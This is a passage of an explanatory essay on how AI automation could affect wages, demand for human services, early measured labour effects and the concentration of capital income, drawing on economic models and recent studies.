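The path to full automation also affects workers. Restrepo considers two extreme cases. In one, developers already know how to automate a task, but firms must wait for enough compute to make automation worthwhile. In the other, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone finds an algorithm for it.

When the supply of compute limits automation, change is gradual. For each skill, software first takes over the tasks that need the least compute. Wages for that skill fall while people are leaving a task and recover once they have left it. This repeats until only the hardest task remains. Total wages rise throughout. In the bread and wine economy, if software could make both goods from the start and compute grew slowly from zero, the wage would rise from half a meal to two-thirds of a meal without ever falling.

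Wages change abruptly when automation is limited by algorithms rather than computing power. The winemakers earned a whole meal because no software could do their job, and they lost that premium as soon as software could. Restrepo shows that a group's pay always drops when software becomes able to do the last of its tasks. Until then, such groups may do extremely well while others have already lost out, so inequality could rise sharply. Thompson and colleagues expect a lack of computing power to delay the automation of some tasks and a lack of algorithms to delay others.

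Even after a sudden breakthrough, firms may need time to build the chips to use it. Korinek and Suh consider a case where many tasks can suddenly be automated, but the necessary compute doesn't exist yet. As investors build it, wages fall until nobody works on those tasks any more. Wages then rise, because further investment makes the remaining human work more valuable. Compute earns unusually high returns at first, but these disappear once there is enough of it.

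### A race between automation and saving

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, whereas in Korinek and Suh's main model the amount of capital depends on how much people save. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a rising threshold, while only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement each other, so more output from the machines' tasks makes people's work more valuable.

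Automation raises wages by letting firms use plentiful machines for more tasks, which increases output and the demand for the human part of the work. It also lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks, which makes each extra worker less valuable. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later, so fast wage growth is poor evidence that wages will not fall later. In one simulation, with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Wages start to plunge when machines can do around 83% of tasks, and they fall by about 85%. Once machines can do 91% of tasks, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does, even though the other 9% still need a person.

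Saving helps workers because extra capital makes labour scarce again. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can get, some always remain for people, and the outcome depends on how quickly that remainder shrinks. Korinek and Suh's formulas, with the parameters from their main simulations, give these long-run results:

| Yearly fall in the share of human-only tasks | Yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
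| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | none, after a collapse |

Faster automation raises wages up to a rate of 9%, because it lets the economy use its capital better. Above that rate, saving has trouble keeping up with automation, and above 18% it can't keep up. The exact percentages depend on the parameters, which make capital very productive, but the pattern of wages rising and then falling does not.

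The human brain is finite, though, so there may be a limit to how complex human tasks can be. In that case machines eventually automate all of them, and wages collapse however much people save. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, if full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes 5 years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, but there are always harder ones left. Wages still collapse, then start to grow again around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up.

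With their parameters, the wage starts at about 1.4 and collapses to 0.5. This is consistent with Restrepo's proof, because 0.5 is also the wage in their model when machines can do nothing. Workers lose everything they gained from partial automation and end up at the minimum the proof guarantees.

Trammell thinks we shouldn't put much weight on the level at which wages settle, because there are many ways to turn a model of today's economy into one where machines replace people perfectly, and they give very different wages. He reports that Korinek agreed the two authors had no particular justification for the way they chose. The prediction that labour's share of income would become tiny doesn't depend on that choice.

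A government could try to slow automation. In the 20-year simulation, limiting it from year 14 keeps wages growing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

Wages might also recover without such limits if AI does scientific research. In a second version of Restrepo's model, better technology multiplies the output of both people and machines. If compute grows by 20% a year and new ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his notation), technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. Wages then also grow by 10% a year, although labour's share still goes to zero. Korinek and Suh likewise find that automated research can lift wages after a collapse. They also find that a fixed resource such as minerals eventually pushes wages down, but they don't combine the two effects in one model.

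### If checking stays human or compute stops growing

Some work might resist automation for longer than Restrepo assumes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still need to verify what AI systems do, and that running more AI systems without more human oversight produces output that only appears valuable. If only people could do this checking, extra compute would add little, and the people who did it could earn a great deal. Restrepo's definition of AGI rules this out because it includes software that can also do the checking, so the disagreement is about whether we'll ever have AGI in his sense.

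Compute may not grow without limit either. Thompson and colleagues show that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The specialised chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But algorithms have theoretical limits too. Without further gains in efficiency, doubling compute would double its cost.

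Automation could then be possible but too expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for decades at many tasks it could already do, even if the cost of the systems halved every year. They think compute might even stop growing because more isn't worth buying. If it stopped at 300 units in the example with 100 workers, labour would keep 25% of income.

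## Whether buyers will pay for a person who feels

Restrepo's ceiling on wages comes from the cost of replacing a worker with compute, and it assumes that customers will accept the replacement. But someone who wants a nurse who feels for her, or a singer who has had his heart broken, might refuse a machine at any price. Sentience would then protect some people's pay directly. How much it protects depends on what these customers want and how much of the economy's spending they control.

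### Four things a customer may want

Suppose a woman pays $30 an hour for someone to keep her widowed father company. She may care only about results, such as whether he eats properly and sleeps better. She may want a human being in the room, perhaps because her religion or sense of decency requires it. She may want a companion who actually feels something for him, or she may be content as long as he believes the companion does. The same question arises in court, where one defendant may want only a correct verdict while another wants a judge who can imagine what prison is like.

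It's easy to confuse these wants because a good human companion meets all four. A machine might not:

| What the customer wants | Could AI that feels nothing supply it? |
|---|---|
| A better result | Yes, if it is good enough at the job |
| A human provider | No |
| A provider who feels | No, though a sentient AI could |
| The belief that the provider feels | Yes, if it can fool the customer |

A customer who wants better results will switch to machines once machines provide them. Customers' other wants can keep people in work, but those jobs are less secure than they seem. A customer who wants a provider who feels has no reason to prefer a human to a sentient machine. She also can't observe feelings directly, so she has to rely on how the provider behaves and what the seller tells her. A dishonest seller only needs to convince her that the provider feels.

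### The same kind of reply under two labels

Researchers can test whether the source of a reply matters apart from its quality by changing only who they say wrote it. Rubin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, which covers nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply labelled as written by either AI or a person. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them.

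The gap was modest, at 0.34 standard deviations in one of the studies, which had 725 participants. With a gap that size, if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a different AI model and 272 people, and found a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. No one in either study was asked to pay for a reply.

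The gap also depended on the kind of empathy. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference for replies that showed understanding, but it mattered for replies that expressed shared feeling or concern. We'd expect this if people want a provider who feels, because software could understand a problem without feeling anything about it. Some participants chose to wait for a human who would read their story but not reply, so they can't have been seeking a better reply. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one user of a stress-relief chatbot likewise distrusted software that can't feel emotions, but another found the chatbot kind while knowing it was automated.

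However, the people in Rubin's experiments who felt comforted by a human were reading words written by an AI. The extra comfort came from believing that a human had written them, and nobody had to pay a human to provide it.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. Participants chose whether to hear from a human or an AI, and the reply really came from the source they chose. Across three studies with 543 people, they chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time on average. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies, and by about 0.2 points when the human replies were a selection of especially good ones, some by trained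 crisis responders.

People who rate AI's replies higher but still choose humans more often seem to want something besides a good reply. But choosing the human cost them nothing, and many who prefer a human when both are free might not when the human costs $100 and the AI costs $1. The best evidence that people will give something up for a human is that many of Rubin's participants waited for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply at once.

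### When customers spend their own money

People often say they would pay extra for human work. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than by AI. Experiments with real payments give much less evidence that people do pay more.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 people to assess a short story and say how much money or work they would give to finish reading it. Readers who thought AI had written the story rated it lower but offered as much as the others to finish it. Afterwards, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

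In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Human designers, 180 of them professionals in creative industries, gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For the rival games, a language model wrote a single design idea, and the same coding agent built it. Buyers named the most they would pay to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version. A computer then drew a random price. If that price was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid it and got the game, so buyers gained nothing by naming a false maximum.

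Buyers who didn't know who had designed the games valued the AI-designed ones 6.8 cents more on average. When the researchers revealed the designers, the gap was still 6.0 cents. It should have shrunk more if buyers wanted human work for its own sake. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

That doesn't rule out a preference for human designers. The reported p-value for the difference between 6.8 and 6.0 is 0.79, which implies a margin of error of about six cents. An experiment of this size might therefore have missed a premium for the human label nearly as large as the AI's whole lead.

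A more serious limitation is that none of these experiments shows what people would pay to have a human companion or therapist instead of a better AI. The story and the one-minute games are products where the maker's feelings may matter little to the buyer. The empathy experiments concern feelings, but they didn't involve prices.

### Customers who only think they have a person

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures, and then named their favourite. Among the 9,152 people who had judged their own favourite, those who liked a picture best were 22 percentage points more likely than others to judge it human-made. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose a favourite that AI had made. Whatever their view of AI art, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI picture and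 believed a human had made it.

The data don't show whether they loved these pictures because they believed a person had made them, or the other way around. Either way, AI had given them both a picture they loved and the belief that a person had made it.

Fundraising shows how this could affect a paid job. In an experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to an AI model and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Compared with that group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

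The researchers didn't tell donors whether they were talking to a human, and donors rated the AI as more empathetic than the human canvassers. The charity pays canvassers to bring in donations, so it has a financial reason to switch to AI whether or not donors would rather talk to a person.

Canvassers might compete better with AI outside this experiment. They had to persuade people by text, without using their voice or presence, and the donations were tiny. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. Donors might also have given less if they had known they were talking to software, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

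Deception can hurt honest workers too. Rubin and colleagues found that participants rated a supposedly human reply as less empathic if they suspected AI had helped to write it, though Zhao's smaller replication found no clear sign of this. A counsellor who writes every word herself may therefore earn less as AI becomes common, because her clients can't be sure that she does. A law could require sellers to disclose their use of AI, but someone would have to catch the sellers who lied. A companion who turns up in person is much harder to fake, at least until robots look convincingly human.

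### Whether more compute can replace the human touch

Restrepo defends his assumption that extra compute can make up for a missing "human touch" by arguing that "quantity has a quality all its own". He imagines an AI that does everything the best therapists do, knows you perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any time. He asks whether you would still insist on a human, or keep a sick child from better medical care because it lacked the human touch. On this view, human warmth can raise the upper limit on a wage but not remove it.

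Other experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that quantity can make AI much more persuasive. In conversations about politics, AI changed people's views more than elite debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54, and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

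But Restrepo's medical example is about results, since parents take a sick child to whoever is most likely to cure her. If a woman wants a human at her father's bedside, more compute won't make a machine what she wants. The choice of the people who preferred human empathy while rating AI's higher is also hard to explain if quality is all that matters. Restrepo's assumption seems reasonable for most work, but it could be false for some services.

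For those services, no amount of compute could replace the worker, so the ceiling on the wage would disappear. Pay would then depend on how much customers spent and how many people competed for the work. Workers who are irreplaceable as a group can still earn little. If a million people want to be poets and only a thousand readers insist on human ones, most of the poets will earn almost nothing.

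### What 5% of spending would be worth

Suppose workers earn 60% of an economy's output, and machines then take over everything except the services that customers will only accept from people. If 5% of spending always goes to those services and output grows 20-fold, workers earn 5% of the new output, which is equal to all of the original output. Their income has risen by two-thirds, while their share of all income has fallen from 60% to 5%.

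They gain only because the economy has grown so much. With 12-fold growth they would break even, and with five-fold growth they would earn less than half their original income. The calculation also gives them the whole 5%. If a third of it went to theatre owners, landlords and booking platforms, workers would get 0.67, barely more than they started with. (They might also earn something from other work, which the example leaves out.)

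If 5% of spending went to these services from the start, and all of it to wages, they would originally have employed one worker in twelve. For them to employ everybody now, customers would have to want twelve times as many hours of care, music and company as before. This is easier to imagine if most people share in the new wealth than if a few thousand owners do nearly all the spending, because each owner has only 24 hours a day in which to use the services.

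The 5% also has to come from people. An AI system that feels nothing has no use for comfort or company, and would pay for them only if its objective happened to require it. If such systems came to control half of all spending and bought none of these services, workers would earn half as much:

| Growth in output | Labour income if people control all spending | Labour income if people control half |
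|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 12-fold | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20-fold | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 40-fold | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If people controlled only half of spending, workers in an economy 20 times as large would earn less than the 0.6 they started with. The same would happen if people still owned everything but invested half of the economy's income in more chips and data centres, because that money wouldn't be spent on human company either.

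## What has been measured of labour displacement so far

The wage models assume software that can do almost any job. No economy has such software yet, so researchers can only measure what happens when AI does part of the work. Some studies test which tasks AI systems can finish unaided. Others measure firms' output and employment, which may change much less than the test scores.

### How long a task AI can finish

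In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ranks software tasks by how long they take a human expert. It gives AI agents more than a hundred of these tasks and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. If an agent solves nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of the four-hour ones and hardly any that take two days, its 50% time horizon is four hours, though the agent itself may need only minutes.

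In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Its estimates for two models from 2025 were 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can't show how much longer the horizons of newer models are.

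An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take an expert two working days. Whether an employer can use it depends on what the failures cost. Suppose a programmer paid $50 an hour needs eight hours for a task, which comes to $400. Software can attempt the same task for $10 and succeeds half the time. If the programmer needs an hour to check the result, the firm pays $60 for the attempt and the check, plus $400 whenever the attempt fails, for an average of $260. If checking takes five hours, the average rises to $460, more than the firm would pay without the software. METR also reports a shorter horizon for 80% success, a rate closer to what most employers would want.

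Software tasks with clear instructions are also easier to automate than most paid projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, when GPT-5 already had a horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's tasks. That score predates every model of 2026, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of what AI can do now. But it shows that a system can do well on one kind of test and fail nearly all of another.

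### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

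The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, such as changes that affected the whole company, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Only about 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of which could have been due to chance.

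Even 1.46 is probably more than most companies would get, because the company studied was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. In code collections started before 2022, the gain was 12% and may have been zero.

Code review became the problem because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, which doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% before the target to 68% by the end, when software reviewed 84%. The share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that measure would miss code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

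The number of people submitting code at the company did not fall as output per developer rose, at least not within ten months. Total pull requests tripled while pull requests per developer doubled, which implies that nearly one and a half times as many people were submitting code. Some of them may have been managers, who increased their output more than any other group.

### Why faster coding need not mean more software

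Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on a task alone. Developers who adopted all of them increased their output by these multiples:

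| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, and releases rose by 30%. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in two marketplaces and hardly at all in one, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The researchers didn't study software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

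Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do at each stage, which includes deciding what to build, checking that the parts fit together and judging whether the result is ready. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When inputs are complements, having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for the human work.

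In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ (theta) is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when that stage gets 1% more from the stage before, starting from the situation without AI. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold, or even without limit, raises that output by only 26%.

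The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the effort people put into later stages stays fixed. If a developer spent half her week writing code and half checking it, and AI took over the writing, she could spend the whole week checking and check twice as much code. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would adjust in this way, but the problem has no simple solution once this adjustment is included.

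The limit also disappears if software does the checking, as Restrepo assumes it eventually will. The company He and colleagues studied has already moved much of its reviewing to software. The 30% rise in releases therefore reflects the tools and working habits of 2022 to 2026 and may not last.

Productivity is also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates studies that time each task separately.

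### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that AI may already be affecting jobs. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Software development and customer service, for example, are highly exposed.

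Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations therefore fell by 19% relative to the less exposed ones. Older workers show no comparable gap.

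A gap of 19% compares employment in exposed and less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If each category would have had 100 young workers, but ten take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones, the categories have 90 and 110 workers. That is a gap of 18%, although everyone has a job. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew.

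Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more off. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, in both exposed and other occupations. Base pay hasn't diverged in the same way, whereas in the simple wage models pay falls until everyone who wants work has it. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them. Where they use it mainly to help with tasks they still do themselves, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This fits the idea that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn on the job.

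Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already growing at different rates before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the researchers' sample than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) responded to an earlier version of the paper, whose diagnosis they consider flawed.

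### Was it remote work?

Lambert and Schindler (2026) suggest another explanation in *The Broken Ladder*, that employers may be less willing to hire beginners for remote jobs. Junior workers' share of new hires has fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019 in the countries they studied, according to Fortune (2026).

The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do remotely, which makes the effects of AI and remote work hard to separate. Lambert and Schindler rely on the occupations where the two differ. When they analyse each factor alone, much greater exposure to it predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

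The timing of the relative decline in junior hiring also favours remote work over AI as the explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. A New York Fed analysis reported in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) likewise linked young graduates' unemployment to remote work and not to AI. Temple University (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist there, found lower earnings among new workers in remote-friendly occupations but no consistent harm in AI-exposed ones.

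Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. They compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| What the comparison takes into account | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
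| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Remote work explains little of the gap here. One of the two studies counts young people in jobs and the other counts junior workers among new hires, so each result could be correct for its own data. Education weakens the AI explanation more. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the eight points left after all three adjustments could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education would also remove part of AI's effect.

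The strongest evidence that AI plays a role is that the gap has kept growing, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and is concentrated where AI does tasks for people. Remote work wouldn't obviously cause either pattern. The two causes may be connected. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine, machine-readable tasks, which would have made them easier to automate later. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

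### Graduates, laid-off workers and other countries

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used an American government survey to test whether unemployment had risen among recent graduates, as we would expect if young people were being shut out of work altogether. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than during the rest of the year, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change this. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

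This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the survey, though she may earn much less than she had hoped.

Results from other countries are mixed:

- In Germany, full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by 14% from the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to an ifo Institute indicator published on 9 November. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. The EU agency Eurofound, by contrast, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the Union. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) describes both.
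- In Canada, the monthly hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports these figures, which run to August 2026.
- In an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, 11% of those using AI had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff, according to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*. Only 9% of those that cut staff gave AI as a main reason, which is about 1% of all the employers using AI.

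The OECD figures suggest that few employers have yet used AI to cut staff. They don't show that AI creates jobs, because the employers that add staff may be growing for other reasons, and a growing firm can more easily afford AI.

People who lose exposed jobs may fare worse than these averages indicate. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) reports an October estimate by Goldman Sachs that Americans laid off from such jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off people, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. The survey behind this estimate doesn't ask whether AI caused the layoff, so the bank inferred this from the occupation, how widely the industry used AI and whether the employer had abolished the post.

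### What partial automation can't tell us

These measurements show how employers respond while they still need people. They seem to hire fewer beginners before they lay anyone off, and they run short of people to check the machines' work. Extending these trends to software that can do whole jobs would be a mistake.

Suppose software does nine-tenths of the work of the 60 clerks at the claims firm, so each clerk can settle ten times as many claims. The firm needs only six clerks if it handles the same number of claims, but it still needs all 60 if lower fees bring in ten times the business, and each clerk may then be worth more to it than before. Employment could rise or fall, depending on how much customers want to buy. Once software does the last tenth too, the firm needs no clerks, however much business it has.

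Steady employment in 2026 is consistent with people always keeping the last tenth of the work, but also with their losing it in a few years. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages rise before they collapse. A larger gap among young workers would not prove that full replacement was coming either, because firms could stop training beginners and still depend on experienced staff.

It would be more informative if software releases started to grow as fast as the amount of code, or if companies stopped all human checking and failures did not increase. Employment of experienced workers is also worth watching. In the ADP data, employment of people over 40 has grown faster in occupations where AI mainly assists workers. That advantage should disappear if AI began to do those jobs from start to finish.

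## What capital owners gain if people own all the machines

If software takes over the last tenth of the clerks' work, people can still live on what they own. In the case most favourable to them, they own and direct every machine, so they receive all the income. How much each person gains depends on what she owns and on whether capital keeps its value as people accumulate more of it.

### Why accumulation used to limit itself

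If the owner of the claims firm had bought each clerk a second computer before software could settle claims, it might have helped a little, but a tenth would have gone unused. When owners accumulate equipment faster than there are people to use it, they have to rent it out for less and bid up the wages of the people who can use it.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how strong this effect is. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2. In a standard model where σ is constant, capital's share of income is

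capital share = aK^ρ / (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K and L are capital and labour relative to their starting levels, and a is the weight on capital, which equals its share at the start. Suppose a is 0.4 and capital grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so aK^ρ shrinks from 0.4 to 0.004 and the capital share falls to 0.004/0.604, or about 0.7%. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, so aK^ρ grows to 4 and the capital share rises to 4/4.6, or about 87%.

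| | Total output | Income from capital | Wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 100 times the capital, σ = 0.5 | 166 | 1 | 164 | 0.7% |
| 100 times the capital, σ = 1 | 631 | 252 | 379 | 40% |
| 100 times the capital, σ = 2 | 2,116 | 1,840 | 276 | 87% |

When σ is 0.5, owners have 100 times as much equipment but earn almost nothing from it. Each owner still had a reason to save, because other owners bore most of the resulting fall in returns.

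Wages rise in every case, even when labour's share drops to 13%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a similar result in a model where people and AI work with the same stock of other equipment. In that model, more AI lowers labour's share if σ is above 1, but lowers wages only if σ is above about 3.

Most estimates of σ for capital as a whole are below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital doesn't easily replace labour. The economist Thomas Piketty argued the opposite in 2013, and concluded that wealth tends to concentrate until a war or a spendthrift heir disperses it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future. The capital share in rich countries has mostly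 stayed between 20% and 40%. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research that attributes much of its measured rise to housing and to firms raising prices further above their costs.

### Machines that need no workers

Now suppose that machines can build, run and repair other machines. In one year, 100 machines produce enough to pay for 30 new ones. Ten wear out, so their owners can spend or reinvest the value of 20 machines, a return of 20%. With 200 machines, output, wear and the surplus all double, and the return is still 20%, because the added machines don't need people to operate them. Economists write output as Y = AK, where K is capital and A is the output per unit of capital, here 0.3. An owner who reinvests the whole surplus doubles her capital about every four years.

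However, the equation assumes that people value the millionth unit of output as much as the first. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell suggested reading Moore's law (the tendency of computing to get rapidly cheaper) as a sign that the value of a calculation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. If the value of machine-made goods fell faster than their quantity grew, capital's share of income could shrink even if machines made nearly everything.

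Trammell expects new kinds of goods to prevent this. An economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. But he accepts that new goods might not prevent it. Patel pointed out that an H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better AI models can do more valuable work on it. That is evidence of growing demand, but only for one product over a short time.

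### How a few owners could end up with almost everything

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and every good has a machine-made version or a close substitute. Almost all income would then come from capital, so income would be at least as unequal as capital ownership. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, which does little to help produce chips or robots.

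Inequality wouldn't necessarily keep growing from there. If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, each person's share of wealth would stay the same.

But suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year. One reinvests four-fifths of its earnings, so its wealth grows by 16% a year, and the other reinvests two-fifths, so its wealth grows by 8%. After 50 years the second family is 47 times as rich as it was, but the first is 36 times as rich as the second. When labour is scarce, accumulation by the rich helps other people catch up, because it lowers the return on capital and raises everyone else's wages. Under full automation, accumulation would not have these effects.

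The rich may also earn higher returns, because they can afford better advice and can buy into private firms that ordinary savers can't. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They expect the trend to continue, because much of an AI company's value lies in secret technology that small investors can't assess.

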